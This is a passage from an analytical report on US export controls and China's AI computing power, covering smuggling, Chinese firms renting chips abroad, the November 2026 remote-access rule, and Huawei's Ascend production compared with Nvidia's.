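Under Juniewicz's median estimate of smuggling, China had between 45% and 68% of the computing power it might have had without the US limits. Across her full range, the shortfall from 2.66 million ranges from almost half to zero. The smuggling estimate therefore affects the result about as much as the choice of counterfactual does, and leaving smuggling out makes the rules look far more effective than they were.

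American rules explain only part of the shortfall, because Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 from August 2025. If Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips, Huawei would probably have sold fewer, so some imports would have replaced Huawei's chips rather than adding to China's total.

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add computing power. When factories are already making all the chips they can, sending a million more H100-equivalents to China would leave American companies and others with a million fewer. The US limits can therefore affect the gap between the two countries by more than the number of chips China goes without.

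Smuggling doesn't fully offset the rules, because smuggled chips cost more. Juniewicz puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled in recent months. A developer with $100 million could buy 4,000 chips at $25,000 each but only 2,000 at twice the price. Nvidia also doesn't service smuggled chips, and it's unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

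National totals also don't show how many chips work together. To train a large model quickly, a developer needs thousands of them connected in one place, but one vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Corvino thinks China may have plenty of chips for running models but not enough of those it needs for training.

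Counting rented chips changes the comparison again. Adding Zakaria's estimate of a million H100-equivalents rented abroad to the table's 1.82 million gives more than 2.8 million, which eliminates the shortfall from 2.66 million. However, Chinese companies would probably have rented some capacity abroad even without the controls.

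## Estimates and cases of Chinese firms renting chips abroad

The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are harder to count than those they own, because cloud companies rarely name their customers. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) knew of no provider that gave the US government a figure for its Chinese rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security was still mapping these rentals in August 2026, three months before the government restricted them.

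### How a rental works

A rental often involves three companies. A data centre operator supplies space, power and cooling, a cloud company owns the chips, and the customer usually has sole use of the servers for the length of the contract. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a customer with such a long contract gets most of the benefits of owning the chips but can't move or sell them.

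Chips rented abroad are well suited to training because a training run works through a fixed set of data for days or weeks, with no users waiting for answers as they would with a chatbot. Developers can therefore train models thousands of miles away, wherever land and power are cheap (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia has cheap land and power, and its state of Johor, next to Singapore, has become the main centre for Chinese rentals.

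80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they brought it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives. They planned to train their model in Malaysia and fly home with it, so none of the chips had to enter China.

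US rules allowed these rentals because the Bureau did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it. Even companies on the Entity List could rent chips. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* quotes a March 2023 Financial Times report that iFlytek, a voice-recognition company blacklisted in 2019, was renting Nvidia A100s. Tan notes that the Bureau could have set conditions on renting in its chip export licences but had not. The Bureau's later reading of its 2023 rule would make some of these rentals illegal.

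### American, third-country and Chinese-owned data centres

Whether a supplier needs an export licence depends on who owns the data centre and where it is.

| Arrangement | Example | Licence needed before November 2026? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud, inside the US | Few public cases | No | No |
| American cloud, abroad | Oracle in Batam, Indonesia | Generally not | Yes, above the limit |
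| Third-country cloud | Aolani, a Singapore company | Generally not | Yes, above the limit |
| Chinese-owned data centre abroad | ByteDance and Alibaba in Malaysia | Yes, since 2023 | Yes |

Little is known about how much computing power Chinese companies rent inside the United States. Tan thinks they prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders.

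Chinese companies have had much less success getting chips for their own data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the Bureau returned every application without a decision. Those chips would have provided about as much computing power as all the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Until November, both companies could use better chips than the H200 in the same countries if someone else owned them.

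### The documented deals

The table shows four rentals as multiples of the new rule's limit of 12 million total processing performance (TPP). The INF Tech figure assumes that its chips are B200s.

| Customer | Provider | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers with suitcases | Data centre in Malaysia | About 2,400 | 3 if H100s |
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 7 |
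| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 45 |
| Tencent | Oracle (cancelled) | 100,000 | 132 if H100s, 300 if B200s |

INF Tech is a Shanghai startup that trains AI systems for finance and science. Tan argues that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems too dismissive, because a startup with that many chips could train a serious model. If they are B200s, they equal about 5,200 H100s, which could provide in about 22 days the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. The best models now take far more computing power than V3 did.

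Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for the B200s in Japan, or $80,000 per chip. Its reported five-year lease with Oracle was much larger. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concerns, so the US government could stop a very large rental without a new rule when the chips' owner was American. The US government has less influence over a Japanese or Singaporean company.

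ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears to rent the most. The research firm SemiAnalysis has called it Oracle's largest customer and expected the two companies' biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach the equivalent of perhaps 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance also runs a cluster of top Nvidia chips in Norway. ChinaTalk thinks ByteDance is the customer that provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs two of the largest sites in Johor. DayOne describes that customer as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform.

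ByteDance's deal with Aolani shows that renting chips can differ little from owning them. Observatory Agent Phenomenology summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the deal involves $2.5 billion of hardware, far more than Aolani had operated before. Aolani owns the chips, but it probably would not have bought so many without ByteDance. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the export rules allowed such clouds "by design". ByteDance planned to use the chips for research outside China and to serve customers around the world, so some of the computing power that Chinese companies rent is for users outside China.

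### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Its missing chips are also central to Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. C4ADS traced $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports to the company between 2022 and 2025 and found that its ownership was unclear.

The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singapore law enforcement inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive at the centre of the scandal over Jensen Huang's resignation. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is ongoing.

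Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau, and that the department delayed the blacklisting for months. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed it to avoid a dispute with China.

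When the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November, it cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing includes no claim that chips were diverted. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export restrictions. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba calls Apex's inclusion a mistake and denies ever diverting restricted chips.

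The listing may change little in practice. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former export-control official at the National Security Council, criticised the Bureau for not applying its foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed. That rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Without it, McGuire argues, Megaspeed could still receive foreign-made AI chips unless another US rule covers them. The November rule now covers the most advanced chips by requiring a licence for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unless the recipient is American, so the omission matters less than it would have a month earlier.

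Megaspeed also complicates estimates of China's computing power, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre counts as rented, but as smuggled if someone moves it to Shenzhen. If analysts count all of Megaspeed's purchases as rented and its missing chips as smuggled, they count the missing chips twice.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

King estimated a range for how much computing power Chinese companies could be renting abroad. For the upper end, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates chip companies sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use leaves about 11 million. King then went through the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "other", which reduced the figure to about 9 million available to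 rent. Chinese companies must be renting far less than that, because businesses everywhere use the same clouds.

King's lower estimate, 670,000, is the sum of the Chinese rentals that journalists had reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. The total leaves out secret deals but may include chips that a provider has promised and not yet installed. King concludes that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by more than 60%.

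The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, instead estimated China's AI computing power from all sources: domestic production, legal imports, smuggling and foreign clouds. Mint reports its October 2026 finding that remote access supplies 24% of the total and smuggling 22%. Before the November rule, the institute forecast that rented computing power would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, and rentals would supply 32% of it.

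King's 60% and the institute's 24% look further apart than they are, because King compares rented chips with those China owns and the institute compares them with the total. If rentals add a fraction a to owned computing power, their share of the total is

a ÷ (1 + a),

so adding 60% makes them 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 37.5% of the total. In the other direction, a 24% share adds 0.24 ÷ 0.76 = 32% to what China owns. The table puts these estimates and ChinaTalk's on both scales.

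| Estimate | Rented H100-equivalents | Share of total | Added to owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.0 million | 36% | 56% |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 | 37.5% | 60% |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | About 1.1 million | 24% | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | 20% | 25% |
| Institute for Progress, for end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% | 47% |

King estimates the highest share for 2026 but the fewest rented chips. An extra 670,000 H100-equivalents would be a 60% increase only if China owned about 1.1 million. That is close to Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025, which excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling raises the number owned to 1.82 million. The same 670,000 would then be a 37% increase and make up 27% of owned and rented chips combined, close to the institute's 24%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about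 how many chips China owns.

ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of China's computing power that is rented fell from more than a third in April to a fifth in November, although its estimate of rented chips rose. The share fell because its analysts built a new model, which raised their estimate of China's total to about 6 million H100-equivalents, more than double the April figure. But rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, which makes them more useful for training. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the computing power China could use to train the most advanced models is rented.

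Satellite images can partly check ChinaTalk's total for rented chips. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) uses company disclosures, satellite images of cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate that one Johor campus holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, about half of that total. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown, and satellite images can't show who is using them. If ByteDance's share of the chips matched its apparent 69% share of DayOne's revenue, it would be using about 400,000 H100-equivalents there.

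ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that the Johor and Batam sites, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ChinaTalk's own estimate of all rented chips rose by only about 200,000 between April and November, so the April figure may have been too high.

Electricity use suggests that even the November figure could be too low. ChinaTalk cites a SemiAnalysis forecast, made before the rule, that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. The Nusajaya campus has 473 megawatts of power for its computers. At that campus's ratio of chips to power, 2 gigawatts would supply about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, though some of the leased capacity probably runs ordinary servers or is still empty.

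### The argument over cutting off access

One argument for restricting rentals is that if a B200 is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese company, it makes little sense to let the company rent 15,000 of them in Japan. The Chinese military may also benefit from these rentals. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examined three years of Chinese military procurement documents and found requests to deploy commercial models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. Many of these models were trained on American-designed chips.

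Opponents can reply that these documents don't show how much the rented chips contributed. Many Chinese models are also free to download, and the military could use older models or foreign ones. Restricting rentals would delay the military's access to better models but wouldn't take away the ones it already has.

One argument for allowing rentals is that the United States can end them later. It can press a cloud company in Malaysia to disconnect a customer, but it can't recall a chip already in Shenzhen. Tan argues that Washington can use this threat only once, so using it too early gives up future leverage for a small gain. But a developer can keep whatever it trained before losing access, as the engineers with the suitcases planned to do. The threat is more useful against companies that rent chips to run models for their users, since they need the chips every day. It also has some force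 against developers, who need to train new models regularly.

Renting might also let the United States watch what Chinese developers are doing. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but they could, and American law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from US cloud providers. This is a better argument for moving Chinese customers to American clouds than for leaving rentals in Johor unrestricted, because non-US companies run the data centres that hold most of the known capacity there. Rhodium Group considers such a move a possible policy, and the November rule allows it by exempting data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk expects the Bureau to deal with that exemption.

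Jensen Huang argues that controls push Chinese buyers towards Huawei. The same argument applies to limits on rentals, because developers who rent Nvidia chips keep writing software for them. Supporters of the rule reply that other customers will take the chips, and 80,000 Hours notes that Amazon expects to be short of computing power this year and next. Other customers could replace the lost sales while the shortage lasts, but that would not stop Chinese developers from switching to writing software for Huawei's chips.

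The best reply to the argument about software is that China is trying to switch anyway. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek was already training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips when the rule came out. It also quotes Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, who thinks tighter limits could speed up China's chip development but that progress will take a while.

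Chinese retaliation is a more immediate risk. When the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. Foreign data centres might also switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

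Retaliation seems the strongest of these arguments for caution. The leverage argument is weaker because trained models can't be taken back, and the surveillance argument mostly applies to a kind of rental that Chinese companies seem to avoid.

### The first weeks of the rule

Within days of the rule, bankers were reassessing plans to fund Aolani's purchase of Nvidia chips for ByteDance, Hindustan Times reports. Aolani probably needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance. According to Mint, Aolani aims to have American companies make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. It had begun to diversify before the rule, signing one American company, FriendliAI, in September.

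Damac, a Dubai company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba's Nvidia computing, abandoned a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia and gave up its deposit. It withdrew one day after the rule took effect and four days after announcing the deal. The timing suggests that the rule was the reason, but Damac has not explained the decision.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in the region and a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed model releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. These statements are consistent with a real loss of computing power, but they were made within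 a few weeks of the rule, and a company whose model is late has an incentive to blame US restrictions.

Mint reports that several data centre operators in Southeast Asia had contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if US export controls changed. They now need new tenants, and James Chai of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore thinks only American companies could match the lost demand. OpenAI already has plans for data centres in Malaysia, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia*. People in the industry told Mint that operators may have to cut prices to attract customers.

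Nvidia has added a location check to its earlier cap on its partners' Chinese business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Puts Export Compliance at the Heart of Its Global Sales Model* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia required specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies where chips are. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, about as many as in Tencent's cancelled Oracle lease. It can help detect smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't show who is using it remotely.

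Nvidia said it would apply the Commerce Department's remote-access rules worldwide. If "worldwide" includes data centres in the United States, its policy is stricter than the law.

China, Singapore and Malaysia have responded cautiously. China's Ministry of Commerce called the rule an abuse of export controls but had not announced any retaliation by early December. Singapore and Malaysia had reacted to the Megaspeed scandal the week before the rule. Singapore confirmed it had investigated the company over possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere. Malaysia said it was checking whether companies had re-exported chips and would not let others use the country to get around export controls.

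Malaysia has much to lose, because data centres and cloud computing made up almost 44% of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, according to eWeek. But it has cooperated with the United States before. 80,000 Hours reports that Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports after the United States threatened to restrict its supply of the chips, and that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

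### The February 2027 deadline

Analysts have had to estimate Chinese firms' rentals abroad from news reports and satellite images. If data centres with large Chinese customers apply for licences before the transition ends on 17 February, the Bureau will have names, locations and quantities for those rentals. The Bureau expects about a hundred extra applications a year. Its decisions will show whether case-by-case review means refusal in practice, as operators in Southeast Asia expect.

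They may also show how widely the Bureau interprets the exemption for recommender systems, which ByteDance uses to choose videos for TikTok's users. If DayOne could claim that most of its chips in Johor serve the video business, much of China's largest known pool of rented chips would be exempt from the rule. The Bureau would then have to check what the chips were used for, which is much harder than checking where they are.

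Enforcement will depend partly on staffing. Mint reports that the United States had eight export-control officers abroad last year, only one of them in Southeast Asia. The US government plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, including new officers in Malaysia and Thailand.

Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that some Chinese companies were also exploring rentals in the United States and Europe through local companies without obvious Chinese ties. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, thinks middlemen could lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. Some small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers might make more money by smuggling their chips into China. A fall in known rentals after February could therefore mean either that Chinese companies have lost the computing power or that they are getting it in less visible ways.

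The public may not learn the results quickly. The Bureau doesn't routinely publish its licensing decisions, and the first detailed figures on H200 approvals came from a congressional committee, six months after the period they covered. Until a similar release, outsiders will have to rely on rental prices in Johor and announcements of new American tenants there.

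## Evidence from chip factories, suppliers and trade

Chinese companies that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips can turn to Huawei and smaller Chinese designers. Whether US rules help or hurt those designers overall depends on the number and quality of chips China can make despite the limits on memory and chipmaking machines.

### Making AI chips in China

To make AI chips, a factory uses a series of machines to build many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin silicon disc. The factory cuts the wafer into dies, each with one copy, and a packaging plant mounts the processor dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* puts the cost of a new factory at $10 billion to $20 billion, including 70% to 80% for machines. Chinese companies are good at packaging, which foreign chip companies have outsourced to them for decades. The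 Chinese companies have more trouble printing the circuits, getting enough working dies from each wafer and making HBM.

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits with light. The best ones use extreme ultraviolet light, cost up to nearly $400 million each and come only from ASML. The United States and the Netherlands have kept them out of China since 2019. Chinese factories use ASML's older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and sell for $60 million to $80 million. With these machines, a factory has to expose the same layer several times to print details fine enough for an AI chip, which slows production and raises costs.

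Ball (2025) told Congress that China depends on these immersion machines for all its advanced AI chips and the memory they need. Export rules bar the best immersion machines from the whole country, but CNAS (2025) points out that they bar older ones only from particular companies. Chinese buyers took 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024. Ball says they stockpile some of these machines and divert others to advanced production lines.

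Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, estimates in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025. Chinese manufacturers planned to make five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage*.

Brown also calculates that China's AI chip output would be around a tenth of America's through 2035 even if China used its existing immersion machines only for AI chips and learned to build every other kind of equipment. If it keeps importing 90 immersion machines a year, it could come close to matching American output within ten years. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* gives the think tank's projection that stopping exports now could leave China making about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Brown's figure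 of a tenth is the most the machines could physically make, and the think tank's is presumably lower because it allows for the phones and other products that also need advanced chips.

A ban would limit growth more than it would limit current production. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end chips.

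SMIC makes most of the processor dies that Huawei gets from Chinese factories. Its main problem is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If there are D defects per square millimetre and a die has area A, then approximately

yield = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. An assumed yield of 70% implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The table applies that rate to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, ignoring waste at the edges.

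| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 19 |

Each of these Ascend chips needs two processor dies. On these assumptions, a wafer is enough for 9 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025, or 31 Ascend 950s, which Huawei introduced in 2026. The 950 has less computing power than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire takes this as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling. They may be, but the smaller dies are also a sensible response, because a wafer of 950s would provide about 16 H100-equivalents, compared with 7 for a wafer of 910Cs.

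At 31 chips per wafer, making 1.5 million Ascends a year would take about 4,000 wafers a month. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025) conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines by the end of 2025. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, 2025) cite estimates of Ascend yields as low as 5%. At that yield, the same output would take 28,000 wafers a month, which SMIC could manage only by making far fewer phone chips.

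Figures for China's future capacity differ tenfold. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. According to Index.vn, Morgan Stanley expects 50,000, even counting some less advanced chips.

Memory is the tightest limit for now. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, will make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascends. Huawei has made far more than that because it had foreign parts in storage.

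### Processors from Taiwan and memory from Korea

Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through an intermediary called Sophgo.

Those TSMC dies could have supplied the processors for every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so the total is about 2 million dies. If packaging ruined a fifth of the dies, Huawei would have needed 2.5 million. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies in these chips. Patel and colleagues disagree, and expected SMIC to be making large numbers by 2025. Either way, Huawei's sales in those two years are poor evidence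 that China can make AI chips on its own.

China also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. The US memory controls initially increased China's imports. Samsung supplied 7 million of the stacks in the month between the controls' announcement on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make about 300,000 910C chips in 2026, but could make over 5 million with unlimited memory. The gap overstates the effect of the controls, because high-bandwidth memory is scarce everywhere. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia is reducing the memory in its next flagship chip. Without the controls, Huawei would have had to bid against Nvidia for the same supply.

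The forecast of 300,000 also looks too low. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 910Cs, which use stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM
- 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, of which about 240,000 use Chinese HBM and the rest smuggled HBM

Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage when a chatbot processes the user's prompt, where slow memory matters least. The controls therefore reduced Huawei's chip output by less than Patel and colleagues expected, but half of the chips it makes are suited to a narrower range of work.

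### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI converts its chip count into H100-equivalents. A 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, and the total implies about 0.79 for a 910C:

1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.79 = 880,000.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, which would make Huawei's output 3.8% of Nvidia's. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is at most 6%.

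McGuire argues mainly from chip quality. He compares the two companies' published plans and finds that the best American chip had about five times the processing power of Huawei's best in late 2025, and that the gap would grow to 17 times by late 2027. He then multiplies each chip's power by assumed production. His high case for 2025 assumed 800,000 Ascend chips, which he called double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many.

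*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) quotes an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei would make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States as a whole.

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei's output | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | US output | 0.9% to 2.3% |
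| McGuire, middle case, December 2025 | 1 million chips | Nvidia's output | 2% |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | 2 million chips | Nvidia's output | 4% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia's output | 3.8% |

A B300 has 3.4 times the processing power of an H100 by the official measure, so the institute's range is about 211,000 to 546,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's higher figure is more recent and includes the chips without HBM, which Huawei was not yet mass-producing in October 2025. The forecasts also share some inputs. For example, Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis, which published the work by Patel and colleagues. But no plausible error in the forecasts would bring Huawei close to Nvidia.

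Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's share could be around 1% in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. That would be about double its 2026 share of roughly 0.5%, counting only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The 3.8% figure for 2026 also includes chips with foreign memory and chips without HBM, so it isn't comparable with the 2028 forecast.

Epoch AI also splits the gap into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power for each gigabyte of memory. By 2028 the first factor falls to 11 and the second rises to 9:

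2026: 73 × 2.7 = 197
2028: 11 × 9 = 99

As China makes more memory, the weakness of Huawei's processors becomes the larger problem. Even with ten times as much smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

The 1% forecast may still be too low because it leaves out chips without HBM. In 2026 the 950PRs alone add about 380,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as the chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips of this kind, but the company could change its plans if memory stays scarce.

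### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Satellite images offer a partial check on these production estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the computing power of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the figure used in the earlier comparison with Colossus 2. The analysts look for signs that a building is running, such as blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers. They then estimate its power from the cooling equipment and its computing power from the chips Huawei probably installed.

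For a building due in 2028, they start from reports that it can hold 100,000 chips and assume that these will be 950DTs. About 76% of the racks in the area are in use, so the building would add

100,000 × 0.76 × 0.505 = 38,000 H100-equivalents,

close to the 37,000 in Epoch AI's projection. The calculation would be too high if Huawei can't get enough chips to fill the racks, which the images can't show.

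Horinger needs about 2.6 times as much electricity as the DayOne campus in Malaysia for the same computing power. It has 170 megawatts for its computers, or 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while DayOne has about 1,235 per megawatt by Epoch AI's estimates. China generates far more electricity than the United States, so the extra power use is more an expense than a limit. Horinger's chips are 910Bs and 910Cs, many of which probably contain Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, so even one of Huawei's largest sites doesn't show what China can make alone.

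### Forecasts that China will supply itself

The claim that local suppliers will meet most Chinese demand by 2028 comes from investment banks. Recent news reports cite UBS, which thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Bernstein, a research firm, has a similar forecast, reported by Aigazine, of $91 billion of local output in 2028 against $88 billion of Chinese demand, with local suppliers taking 93% of sales. An earlier Bernstein report, *中国AI*, expected about 55% self-sufficiency by 2027, and the newer figures for that year, $39 billion of output and $69 billion of demand, give 57%. Bernstein therefore expects nearly all the remaining progress to come in 2028, when it forecasts that output will more than double.

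Other forecasts use different definitions. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that local chips will take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026. Goldman Sachs counts wafers for all advanced chips, including those for phones. It expects China to make 410,000 a month by 2035, enough to meet 66% of the demand for 619,000, according to Observatorio Global's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*.

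These forecasts are compatible with Huawei making 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, because they measure local suppliers' share of the Chinese market, not their output relative to Nvidia's. For example, if all Chinese designers together made 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Chinese companies imported another 170,000, local suppliers would have about 90% of the Chinese market. Their output would still be only about 1.5% of the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. A rising local share can also be a sign of shortage, since a new restriction that blocked the imports would raise the share to 100% and leave China with fewer chips.

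The banks are still more optimistic than Epoch AI about quantities. At $20,000 per chip, roughly what Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, $91 billion buys 4.6 million chips. If each has half the power of an H100, they equal 2.3 million H100s, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, or only $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips. At that price, $91 billion buys 11.4 million chips, equal to 5.7 million H100s, which is still only about 6% of Nvidia's expected output.

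### The argument that controls backfire

Jensen Huang's argument that the controls help Huawei assumes that Chinese buyers switch to local chips, that the revenue pays for research, and that the research closes the gap in quality. It also assumes that the controls caused the switch.

Chinese buyers have been switching to local suppliers, whose share of AI chip sales was 19% in 2023, according to Bernstein, and 40% in 2025, according to UBS. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intended to use these chips only to run models. According to Epoch AI, it had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but had gone back to Nvidia. By November 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly training V5 on Huawei's chips, so the switch may be spreading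 from running models to training them.

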